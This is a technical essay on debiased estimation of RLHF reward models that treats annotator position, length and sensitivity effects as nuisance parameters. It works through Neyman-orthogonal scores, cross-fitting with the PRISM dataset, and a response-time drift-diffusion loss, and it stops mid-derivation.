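# Debiased estimation of reward models with annotator effects as nuisance parameters

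## How annotator effects enter a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how strongly people would prefer that answer to others. Developers of large language models train it on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and training raises the score of the picked answer relative to the other. The annotator may be a paid worker, a volunteer or, often, another AI system, called a judge.

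Some annotators choose carefully, and others click through. Some tend to prefer whichever answer they read first, and some like long answers almost regardless of content. These habits affect the labels, and through them can affect the learned reward. Econometricians have a standard method for estimating one quantity when the data also depend on others that are known only roughly. It relies on Neyman orthogonality, the property that small errors in those other quantities have no first-order effect on the estimate of interest. How much this method can help with reward models depends on where the annotators' habits enter.

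### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure for fitting a language model to people's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and fit the reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with a high reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. This last stage therefore trains the language model to cater to any annotator habit that affects the reward.

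The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. For one comparison, with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

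$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. When it trails, the next update moves the two scores towards the right order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, which is statistically correct.

The reward function is a large neural network. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer that predicts the next word with a scalar head, which outputs a single number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually comes from the network's internal state at the last token of the text. The reward is then $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is that internal state (a vector of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, a small open model) and $\eta$ holds the weights of the head. Developers usually train $\phi$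 and $\eta$ together, but much of the statistical theory holds $\phi$ fixed and treats only $\eta$ as unknown, which is a far easier problem.

Comparisons within a prompt identify only differences in reward. Adding any constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ unchanged, and therefore the probability of every label. So a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself, and scores can't be compared across prompts, such as one about tax law and one about poetry. This doesn't harm the reinforcement-learning stage. Under the usual penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy gives each answer its original probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, and the rescaling cancels $c(x)$.

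### One equation for the labels

Bradley-Terry has no annotator in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "no annotator effects" as one of the model's assumptions and concedes that practice often violates them. A modest extension makes room for the habits. Let annotator $k$ see answer $y_1$ first and $y_2$ second, and let $\ell(y)$ measure a surface feature, such as length in standard deviations. Then

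$$\log\frac{P(k \text{ picks } y_1)}{P(k \text{ picks } y_2)} = \gamma_k\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] + \beta_k + \lambda_k\big[\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big].$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the annotator's sensitivity, or how strongly the choice responds to a given difference in reward. The position effect $\beta_k$ is positive if the annotator favours the first-shown answer and negative if they favour the second. The coefficient $\lambda_k$ is the annotator's personal taste for the surface feature. When $\gamma_k = 1$ and $\beta_k = \lambda_k = 0$, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

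*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses nearly this equation, with an extra term for judges that favour answers from their own model family. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) use closely related equations. This gives some support for the choice of terms, but all of this work concerns AI judges and the ranking of a fixed list of systems, which is easier than training a reward model on unlimited text.

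The position effect can be sizeable for AI judges. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges picked the first-shown answer 61–66% of the time, which corresponds to a $\beta_k$ of about 0.45 to 0.66 if the answers are equally good and somewhat more if they are not. The evidence for people is weaker. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that humans chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges favoured the second answer. Individual humans could still have leaned in opposite directions that averaged out. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often.

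The equation does not determine all of its parameters. Doubling every reward and halving every sensitivity leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting one annotator's sensitivity to 1. The taste term has a deeper problem. Adding $\delta\,\ell(y)$ to the reward and subtracting $\gamma_k\delta$ from each $\lambda_k$ also leaves every probability unchanged. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a single judge with a free score for each answer, and checks it on 48 sets of real judgments. The data did not favour one split between quality and length over another, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Comparisons can still show how annotators' tastes differ from one another. The position effect does not have this problem, because the same pair can appear in both orders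 while its text stays the same.

Prompt difficulty can enter in two ways. A hard prompt may lower the ratings of all its answers. This shift is another $c(x)$, so it cancels, as does the shift from a strict annotator who marks everything down. A hard prompt may also make choices noisier, in which case sensitivity depends on the prompt and $\gamma_k$ becomes $\gamma_k(x)$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three nested models: one sensitivity for everybody, one per annotator, and one per annotator and topic. When they fit the third to real data, they fix the scale by setting every annotator group's sensitivity on the first topic to 1. Fixing one group's sensitivity would have been enough. Fixing them all also assumes that the groups are equally sensitive on that topic, which nobody has checked.

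### Target and nuisance

The target is the quantity the analyst wants to estimate, here the reward function $r$ or its coefficients $\eta$, up to the prompt constant and the choice of scale. The nuisance parameters are everything else in the equation that affects the labels: the sensitivities, position effects and tastes, and any variation in them across prompts.

The analyst must decide which annotator effects are nuisance and which reflect quality, because the data do not determine this. Position is an easy case, since nobody wants a language model to learn that an answer is better because it came first. Length is less clear, because a longer answer serves some readers better. The result of Xu and colleagues means that an analyst who treats the shared preference for length as nuisance is making an assumption about quality. Some researchers want to estimate the disagreement between annotators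 instead of removing it, which changes the target of estimation.

### Why ordinary training lets the effects in

The standard training example has three parts: a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) still uses this format with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, although it describes preference data as noisy and often produced by AI judges. The format doesn't record which annotator $k$ made the choice or the order in which the answers were displayed. Liu and colleagues point out in *OSCAR* that relabelling the winner as the first answer erases the information needed to estimate a position coefficient.

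What the loss then fits is an average. Let $\bar P$ be the probability that an annotator chooses $y$ over $y'$, averaged over the annotators who judge the pair and the orders in which they see it. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, training drives the fitted difference towards

$$\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y') \approx \log\frac{\bar P}{1-\bar P}.$$

The sign is only approximate because there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the averages at once. Cai and colleagues show that there is generally no such set when a judge has any position effect, even after averaging over both orders. A habit can do three kinds of damage, depending on how it enters $\bar P$.

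Annotator effects can shift the reward. Suppose all annotators have sensitivity 1, no position effect and a preference for length of 0.4 per standard deviation. Answer A is better by 0.5, but answer B is longer by two standard deviations. The log-odds in favour of B are then $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$, so 57% of annotators choose B and the reward model ranks the worse answer higher. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise but does not remove the bias. Real judges can be much more biased than this. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content in every pair they tried, although the strongest judges in their set showed no such bias. Position can also shift the reward. Suppose two systems write equally good answers, one of them appears first 80% of the time, and $\beta_k = 0.5$. That system wins 57% of comparisons and gains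 a lead of 0.3 in reward, provided that the network can recognise its answers by their style.

Ignoring annotator effects can also shrink or stretch the reward. Suppose half the labels come from careful annotators with sensitivity 1 and half from people who click at random, with sensitivity 0. For a true difference of 2, the careful annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time and the others 50%. The pooled rate is 69%, which gives a fitted difference of 0.80. True differences of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.47, 0.80 and 1.05, so the order is preserved but larger differences shrink by a greater proportion. Ignoring a position effect can shrink the reward in a similar way. In an example from *OSCAR* by Liu and colleagues, a judge with sensitivity 1 and position effect 1 sees the better answer first in 40% of comparisons, and a fit without a position term estimates the sensitivity as 0.528.

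The shrinking matters mainly because it varies across prompts. If it were uniform, developers could undo it by adjusting the penalty $\tau$. Suppose specialists with sensitivity 2 label the coding prompts and a hurried crowd with sensitivity 0.5 labels the poetry. A true reward difference of 1 becomes 2 in coding and 0.5 in poetry. With $\tau = 1$, reinforcement learning should multiply the odds of the better answer by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ in both domains. Instead, it multiplies them by 7.4 in coding and 1.6 in poetry, so the language model changes too much in coding and too little in poetry.

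The least harmful annotator effect is extra noise. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the information in a label is proportional to the square of the annotator's sensitivity. If the fit uses the correct sensitivities, 400 labels from an annotator with sensitivity 1 estimate a small reward difference with a standard error of 0.1. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the standard error is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,600 labels. The estimate is still centred on the true difference, so collecting more labels solves the problem in this case. A careless annotator can cause shrinkage instead if the fit doesn't account for the carelessness.

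Noise from personal tastes is a little harder to reduce, because it shrinks only with more annotators, not with more labels from the same ones. Suppose tastes for length average zero across the population, with a standard deviation of 0.4. For answers two standard deviations apart in length, the average taste of ten annotators is then typically off by about 0.25 in log-odds.

### PRISM as a running example

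Testing any of this on real preferences requires a dataset that records who made each judgment, and few do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recurs in this literature. It covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each completed a survey on background and values, then held up to about six conversations with language models on topics they chose. For the opening prompt, they saw up to four answers from different models, from a pool of 21, and rated each on a slider recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each tied to a pseudonymous participant. *PRISM-X* (2026) still describes datasets with these features as few.

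PRISM's designers instructed the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not confound preferences. Extra characters still raised scores, while refusals and line breaks lowered them. Together, such surface features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kirk and colleagues called for better methods of separating style from content and of removing fixed effects for participants, models and conversations, which is close to what the econometric approach does.

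PRISM contains ratings but no direct choices, so analysts have to construct the comparisons. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, kept the opening turns and counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as preferred. This gave them 42,306 comparisons, or about 28 per participant. They then modelled sensitivity as a function of personal traits. Compared with the baseline group, estimated sensitivity was 0.28 higher for participants aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had ever used one directly.

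The intervals around these figures are very narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the older group), but they are questionable because the theory behind them assumes independent comparisons. Four ratings yield up to six pairs, and those pairs share ratings. The estimates may also be confounded, meaning that a common cause affects both which prompts and answers people judge and how they judge them. Liu and colleagues treat personal traits as independent of the prompts and answers when they interpret their conditions. But in PRISM people wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that older participants asked more about elections and travel. Some of older people's apparent sensitivity may therefore come from the topics they asked about.

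## The case for orthogonal losses and cross-fitting

An analyst with records like PRISM's can try to estimate the annotators' habits alongside the reward, but there are many habits and few labels about each, so the estimates will be rough. Econometricians often face the same problem, for example when they want to estimate the effect of a price on sales and dozens of other things affect both in unknown ways. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) proposed a method for such cases in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. The analyst estimates the nuisance with any machine-learning method that predicts well, then estimates the target in a way that limits the effect of errors in the nuisance estimate.

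If this worked for reward models, developers wouldn't need to know how position, length and topic combine in each annotator's choices. A flexible model could learn that imperfectly, and its mistakes would have little effect on the estimated reward.

### Two biases and their remedies

The method is easiest to follow with numerical labels. Suppose annotators report how much better the first-shown answer is, as a number $Y$, and

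$$Y = \theta D + g(W) + U.$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as accuracy, and $\theta$ is the target. $W$ describes the annotator and the context, $g(W)$ is what they add to the label, and $U$ is noise that averages zero whatever $D$ and $W$ are. Let $\theta = 1$, let $U$ have a standard deviation of 1, and let every annotator add 0.5 for the first position. The stronger system's answer usually comes first, so $D$ has a mean of 1. Its standard deviation is also 1.

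Machine-learning methods regularise, which means that they pull their estimates towards something simple to avoid fitting noise. Suppose this gives $\hat g = 0.4$ instead of 0.5. The obvious next step is to subtract 0.4 from every label and regress the remainder on $D$. With unlimited data, this plug-in estimate comes to

$$\frac{E[D(Y-\hat g)]}{E[D^2]} = \frac{2\theta + 0.1\times 1}{2} = 1.05.$$

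The leftover 0.1 of position effect mostly accompanies positive values of $D$, so the regression credits it to accuracy. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this regularisation bias. Their remedy is to estimate a second nuisance, $m(W)$, the mean of $D$ given $W$, and to multiply by $D - \hat m(W)$ instead of $D$. Suppose this estimate is also off by 0.1, so that $\hat m = 1.1$. Then

$$\frac{E[(D-\hat m)(Y-\hat g)]}{E[(D-\hat m)D]} = \frac{0.9\,\theta - 0.1\times 0.1}{0.9} = 0.989.$$

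The bias has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.01. Halving both nuisance errors would halve the plug-in bias to 0.025 but cut the new bias to a quarter, 0.0026. $D - m(W)$ is the part of the accuracy difference that the context could not predict. It averages zero in every context, so a leftover position effect is almost uncorrelated with it, and the remaining bias comes from the product of the two errors. Chernozhukov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where a random forest estimated the nuisance. The plug-in estimates lay far to one side of the truth, and the corrected ones centred on it.

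The second bias comes from overfitting. If $\hat g$ is fit to the same labels that are later used to estimate $\theta$, it picks up a little of each label's own deviation, including the part due to $D$. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that slight overfitting is enough, using an artificial estimator that equals the true $g$ plus a small fraction of each label's deviation from it. The fraction shrinks only slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so the estimator is excellent by ordinary standards. But if the fraction is 2.5% at 10,000 labels, the estimate of $\theta$ in the example above is 2.5% too low, which is 2.5 standard errors, and the bias grows relative to the standard error as $n$ increases.

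Cross-fitting removes this bias by estimating the nuisance for each label using only data from other folds. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' simulation, it eliminated the shift without making the estimates more variable. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) still presents the method as a combination of orthogonal losses and cross-fitting to address the two biases.

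### The score for a linear reward head

Real preference labels are choices, so the correction has to work inside a logistic model. Let $Y = 1$ if the annotator picks the first-shown answer and 0 otherwise. Let $D = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the network's internal states for the two answers, and let $\theta$ be the weights of the reward head. (These were $\eta$ in the previous section, but econometricians usually reserve that letter for the nuisance.) The model is

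$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta^\top D + g(W), \qquad p = P(Y=1 \mid D, W).$$

This is the earlier equation for the labels with every sensitivity set to 1. The position effect and the taste for length make up $g(W)$, if $W$ contains the annotator's identity and the difference in length.

Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ at which the derivative of the log-likelihood, called the score, averages zero. For one comparison this derivative is $(Y-p)D$. Now let $g$ be wrong by a small amount $t\,h(W)$, where $h$ is any function of the annotator and context. The expected score then changes at the rate $-E[p(1-p)\,h(W)\,D]$, which is generally not zero, so an error in $g$ passes straight into $\theta$. The orthogonal score is

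$$\psi = (Y-p)\big(D - m(W)\big), \qquad m(W) = \frac{E[p(1-p)D \mid W]}{E[p(1-p)\mid W]}.$$

Here $m(W)$ is again a mean of $D$ given $W$, but it weights each comparison by $p(1-p)$, the variance of the label. At the true parameters, the expected score is insensitive to small errors in either nuisance:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}E[\psi]\Big|_{g + t h} = -E\Big[h(W)\,E\big[p(1-p)(D-m(W)) \mid W\big]\Big] = 0,$$

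$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}E[\psi]\Big|_{m + t k} = -E\big[(Y-p)\,k(W)\big] = 0.$$

The first derivative is zero because of how $m$ is defined. The second is zero for any function $k$ because $p$ is the true mean of $Y$ given $D$ and $W$. Together, these two conditions are Neyman orthogonality for this model. *Post-Selection Inference for Generalized Linear Models with Many Controls* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wei, 2013) derived this score for the case where $g$ and $m$ are linear in a long list of variables. *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner, 2026) traces the general method to Jerzy Neyman's 1959 work. The method is to subtract from the target's score the part that can be predicted from the nuisance scores, and use the remainder.

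Weighting the mean of $D$ by the label's variance matters. Suppose $\theta = 1$, $g = 0$, and $D$ is 0 in half the comparisons and 2 in the rest. The label's variance is 0.25 in the first half and 0.105 in the second, so the weighted mean of $D$ is 0.59, while the plain mean is 1. If nothing is subtracted from $D$, the derivative of the expected score in $g$ is $-0.105$. Subtracting the plain mean changes it to $+0.073$, which is little better, and subtracting the weighted mean makes it zero.

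If $\hat g$ is too high by 0.1 in this example, the plug-in estimate of $\theta$ is 0.95. The orthogonal estimate is 1.016 if $\hat m$ is also too high by 0.1, and 1.004 if both errors are half as large. Even when $\hat m$ is correct, an error of 0.1 in $\hat g$ leaves a bias of 0.002, because choice probabilities are nonlinear and orthogonality removes only the first-order effect of the error.

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model*, use a different score that removes this last bias too:

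$$\big\{Y e^{-\theta^\top D} - (1-Y)\,e^{g(W)}\big\}\big\{D - m_0(W)\big\}.$$

Here $m_0(W)$ is the mean of $D$ among comparisons in which the annotator picked the second-shown answer. Their full version also has a weight that depends on $W$ and affects only precision. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it stays consistent if either $g$ or $m_0$ is correct, whereas the first score needs $g$ to be correct. A real drawback with noisy annotators is that surprising labels can carry a lot of weight. For example, if an annotator picks a first-shown answer that trails by 4 in reward, the exponential factor is $e^4 \approx 55$.

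Fitting $\theta$ and $g$ together is the right choice when $g$ has only a few parameters and there is no penalty. The joint fit forces the nuisance scores to average zero, so the extra term in the orthogonal score vanishes. Ahrens and colleagues make the same point about linear regression, where the joint fit and the residual-on-residual fit give identical estimates. Orthogonalisation helps when $g$ is too complicated to fit without regularisation, as it probably would be if topic, length and annotator background interact.

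Sensitivity is harder to accommodate because it multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. If the log-odds are $\gamma(W)\,\theta^\top D + g(W)$ with $\gamma$ unknown, Neyman's recipe also requires subtracting from the score whatever $\theta^\top D$ can predict. The remaining score is informative about the direction of $\theta$ but not its scale. This is expected, since choices never determined the scale, but it means that the simple score above relies on annotators being equally sensitive.

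So far the evidence for these logistic scores comes from theorems and tests outside preference learning. Belloni and colleagues ran simulations in which naive variable selection gave misleading intervals and their own estimators did well. Liu, Zhang and Zhou added an application to a Chilean reform of access to emergency contraception.

### Cross-fitting in five folds

With PRISM's 42,306 comparisons, an analyst would go through these steps:

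1. Divide the comparisons at random into five folds of about 8,460. Comparisons built from the same opening prompt share ratings, so they must stay in the same fold.
2. Set fold 1 aside. On the other four folds, about 33,850 comparisons, fit a preliminary model of the choices with the usual regularisation. This gives $\hat g$ and a predicted probability $\tilde p$ for each comparison.
3. On the same four folds, regress each component of $D$ on $W$, weighting each comparison by $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$. This gives $\hat m$.
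4. Return to fold 1, and use these two models to compute $\hat g(W)$ and $D - \hat m(W)$ for every comparison in it.
5. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside. Every comparison now has nuisance values from models that never saw it.
6. Pool all five folds and solve for the $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\sum_{i \in \text{fold } k}\Big(Y_i - \sigma\big(\theta^\top D_i + \hat g_{-k}(W_i)\big)\Big)\big(D_i - \hat m_{-k}(W_i)\big) = 0,$$

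where $-k$ marks models fitted without fold $k$.

The analyst could also solve for $\theta$ separately in each fold and average the five answers. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend pooling because it is more stable. They also found that four or five folds worked better than two in their examples and simulations. More folds leave more data for estimating the nuisance, which is usually the harder part to learn. The random split adds some noise, so it makes sense to repeat the procedure with several splits.

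Step 2 is harder in a logistic model than in a linear one, where ordinary regression can estimate the nuisance functions directly. In a logistic model, $g$ sits inside the log-odds together with $\theta^\top D$, and most off-the-shelf learners only predict averages. Liu, Zhang and Zhou get around this by fitting the full choice probability with any learner, converting it to log-odds, and regressing those on $D$ and $W$ in turn to split them into two parts. They note that a neural network can estimate $g$ directly if its last layer adds a linear function of $D$ to a flexible function of $W$. Reward models are already neural networks, so they can use this design.

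### How accurate the nuisance has to be

The orthogonal estimate in the linear example was still off by 0.011. How much that error matters depends on the sampling noise. With 10,000 labels, the estimate's standard error is also about 0.011, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 83% of the time. The plug-in estimate is off by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.007, so its interval would almost never contain the true value.

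As $n$ grows, the standard error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. If both nuisance errors shrink like $n^{-a}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-2a}$. The bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error only if $2a > 1/2$, so the nuisance estimates must converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 labels, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, the error in the example, and at a million it is 0.032. If the errors shrank at exactly this rate, the bias would remain one standard error however large $n$ became. Without orthogonality, the nuisance estimates would have to converge faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which flexible methods generally can't achieve.

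In the linear model, an accurate $\hat m$ can make up for a poor $\hat g$, because only the product of their errors matters. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that when $m$ is known exactly, $\hat g$ may converge arbitrarily slowly. In the logistic model, $m$ remains unknown even when randomised display order makes the mean of $D$ zero, because the weights $p(1-p)$ depend on $g$. The logistic score also has a remainder that depends on the square of the error in $\hat g$, as the 0.002 above showed, and even a perfect $\hat m$ doesn't remove it.

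Chernozhukov and colleagues cite results showing that penalised regressions, some forests and some neural networks can reach the required rate if the nuisance has a simple enough structure. Ahrens and colleagues warn, however, that off-the-shelf algorithms may not reach it, and that analysts often struggle to tell how good a nuisance estimate is. In one example, they estimate how the pay for a task on the crowdwork platform MTurk affects the time it takes to fill, controlling for the text of the task description. The estimate varied substantially between reasonable learners. Reward modelling also involves text, so I expect the same sensitivity there. A separate parameter for each annotator is a harder case still, and Bonhomme and colleagues show that it generally violates the $n^{-1/4}$ condition.

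### When the target is a whole reward function

Chernozhukov and colleagues' theorems concern a few coefficients. A reward head can have thousands, and developers usually train the layers beneath it too, so the target becomes the whole function $r$. *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019) extends the idea to this case, with guarantees that cover neural network targets.

They work with a loss instead of a score. Let $L(r, g)$ be the expected loss of reward function $r$ when the nuisance is $g$, and let $r^*$ be the best available reward function under the true nuisance $g_0$. The loss is Neyman orthogonal if its mixed derivative vanishes at that point:

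$$D_g D_r L(r^*, g_0)[\,r - r^*,\; g - g_0\,] = 0.$$

In words, a small error in the nuisance doesn't tilt the loss in favour of a different reward function. The procedure is to estimate the nuisance on one half of the data and minimise the loss on the other half, with any algorithm at either stage. If the nuisance error has size $\varepsilon$ and the loss is sufficiently curved, Foster and Syrgkanis prove that

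$$\|\hat r - r^*\|^2 \;\le\; C_1 \cdot (\text{error of the second stage alone}) + C_2\,\varepsilon^4.$$

A nuisance error of 0.1 therefore adds on the order of 0.0001 to the squared error, or 0.01 to the error itself, as in the linear example. Without orthogonality, it would typically add 0.01 to the squared error. The constant $C_2$ grows quickly as the loss gets flatter, and the logistic loss is flat for lopsided comparisons. Its curvature is 0.25 at even odds and 0.007 when the log-odds reach 5. Datasets full of lopsided comparisons would therefore benefit less.

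Foster and Syrgkanis prove a second theorem for losses without enough curvature, in which error in the nuisance estimate adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the excess loss. The theorem requires orthogonality at every candidate function, not only at the best one. Their treatment-effect example has this property, so its guarantee holds even when no candidate equals the true function. The logistic score above is orthogonal only at the truth, so the same guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

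For a linear head, a suitable loss is close to what developers already use. It is the ordinary logistic loss with log-odds

$$\theta^\top\big(D - \hat m(W)\big) + \hat h(W),$$

where $h(W) = g(W) + \theta^\top m(W)$ is the weighted average of the log-odds given $W$. The analyst centres the features, adds an offset and trains as usual. For a general reward function, the centring applies to the reward difference itself, so training must keep re-estimating its weighted average given $W$ as the network changes, at some extra computing cost.

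*Orthogonal Statistical Learning* also gives a general method for adding a correction term to a loss, and *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) restates it. The basic version covers nuisances that are averages of something observed, such as the probability of receiving a treatment. It does not cover an annotator's taste, which is an unobserved term in the log-odds rather than an average of this kind.

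Other researchers have since built orthogonal losses for related targets. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses one to learn a function of context instead of a single number. *Rank-Learner* (2026) is closer in form to a reward model. It learns which of two people would benefit more from a treatment, using the same pairwise cross-entropy as Bradley-Terry, and replaces each label with a corrected one that can fall below 0 or above 1. Its orthogonality proof covers errors in predicted outcomes and treatment probabilities, so it doesn't transfer directly to annotators' habits. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies an orthogonal loss to reward learning, with response times as extra data.

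When the target is a whole function, Foster and Syrgkanis bound the prediction error but don't provide confidence intervals. A developer who wants to know whether a particular coefficient differs from zero still needs the theory for low-dimensional targets.

### What the theory assumes

Ahrens and colleagues stress that the method is useful only after the analyst has defined the target and understood the assumptions that connect it to the data. Reward models require three main assumptions of this kind, and collecting more labels does not make any of them true.

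The model of the target has to be correct, which in the linear case means that the log-odds equal $\theta^\top D$ plus a function $g$ of $W$. If annotators differ in sensitivity, or if some value accuracy more than others, $\theta$ no longer describes any particular annotator. A more flexible $g$ cannot fix this, because $g$ only absorbs effects that add to the log-odds.

There must also be no unmeasured confounding, so $W$ has to contain every common cause of what people judge and how they judge it. In PRISM, older participants asked more about elections. If $W$ records age but not topic, and people judge answers about elections differently, the orthogonal estimate keeps the full error from omitting topic. Omitting a habit unrelated to $D$ would only add noise to a linear regression, but in a logistic model it also shrinks $\theta$ towards zero.

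The third assumption is overlap, which requires some variation in $D$ that $W$ leaves unexplained, because the score uses only that variation. Suppose only specialists label coding prompts. If they prefer long answers to coding questions, it is impossible to tell from the data whether length helps in coding or specialists simply like it. Separating the two would require other annotators to judge some of the same prompts. Overlap also fails if $W$ includes the difference in length and $D$ contains a feature that measures length. The weighted mean then predicts that feature perfectly, so the feature's residual is zero and its coefficient is undetermined. This is the earlier problem of separating quality from length, which orthogonality does not solve.

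### A different kind of projection

Machine-learning researchers also speak of orthogonality when they remove a bias from a network's representation. They look for a direction $v$ in the internal state $\phi$ that tracks a feature such as length, and replace $\phi$ with $\phi - v v^\top \phi$, which has no component along $v$, so the reward head can no longer use that direction.

Imposing Neyman orthogonality subtracts a prediction from the equation used to estimate $\theta$, but leaves the representation unchanged. After estimation, the reward model scores new answers with the full $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, without using $g$ or $m$.

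The two methods can give very different rewards. Suppose a representation has two features, accuracy and length, and the true reward depends only on accuracy, with weights $(1, 0)$. Longer answers tend to be more accurate, so the search for a length direction might return $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting it out changes the weights to $(0.64, -0.48)$, which reduces the weight on accuracy by 36% and penalises length. An orthogonal score with the right $W$ would target $(1, 0)$.

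The difference is clearest for position. A reward model processes one answer at a time, so its representation of an answer has no direction that encodes whether the answer appeared first. Projection therefore has nothing to remove, but a position effect can still bias $\theta$ through the labels, as it did in the linear example.

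## An orthogonal reward loss that uses response times

People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so an annotator's response time contains information that the choice alone does not. *Preference Learning with Response Time*, by Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis, uses these times to learn rewards. It is the most direct test so far of Neyman orthogonality in reward learning, and it applies the theorems of *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, which Syrgkanis co-wrote.

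The nuisance parameter in this work is the average response time for each pair of answers. An analyst needs it to turn response times into rewards but can only estimate it roughly. The model doesn't include position effects or personal tastes, so the results bear on annotator effects only indirectly.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. Let $X$ be a pair of answers and $r(X)$ the difference in their rewards. Evidence starts at zero and drifts at speed $r(X)$, while random noise pushes it up and down. The annotator picks the first answer ($Y=1$) if the evidence reaches a barrier at $+a$, and the second ($Y=-1$) if it reaches $-a$. The response time $T$ is how long this takes. A cautious annotator has a high barrier, and so decides slowly and makes few mistakes. The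 model implies

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\,r(X)}},\qquad E[T\mid X]=\frac{a\tanh(a\,r(X))}{r(X)}.$$

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with log-odds $2a\,r(X)$, so the barrier acts as the annotator's sensitivity. Sawarni and colleagues set $a=1$ in their main analysis, which makes their rewards half the log-odds.

Response times are most useful for pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. When the reward difference doubles from 2 to 4, the chance of picking the better answer rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which is hard to detect without hundreds of labels. But the mean response time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25 in the model's units.

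The link between times and rewards is that distance equals speed times time. By the moment of decision, the evidence has moved from zero to $aY$. The noise averages out, so the expected distance is $r(X)\,E[T\mid X]$. With $a=1$ this gives

$$r(X)=\frac{E[Y\mid X]}{E[T\mid X]}.$$

### From a naive loss to an orthogonal one

The identity suggests fitting a model $t(X)$ of the mean response time and then minimising

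$$E\big[(Y-r(X)\,t(X))^2\big].$$

For each pair, the best fit is $r(X)=E[Y\mid X]/t(X)$, so an error in the time model $t$ directly affects the learned reward. For a pair with a true reward difference of 2, $E[Y\mid X]$ is 0.964 and the true mean time $t_0$ is 0.482. If $t$ is 10% too high, the learned difference is 1.82, which is 9% too low.

Such errors are likely, because the mean time is a nonlinear function of the features even when the reward is linear in them. Maximum likelihood would avoid the separate time model, but the density of $T$ is an infinite series. Sawarni and colleagues reject this approach as intractable in their conference slides.

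Their orthogonal loss adds a correction:

$$L(r;\tilde r,t)=E\Big[\big(Y-(T-t(X))\,\tilde r(X)-r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

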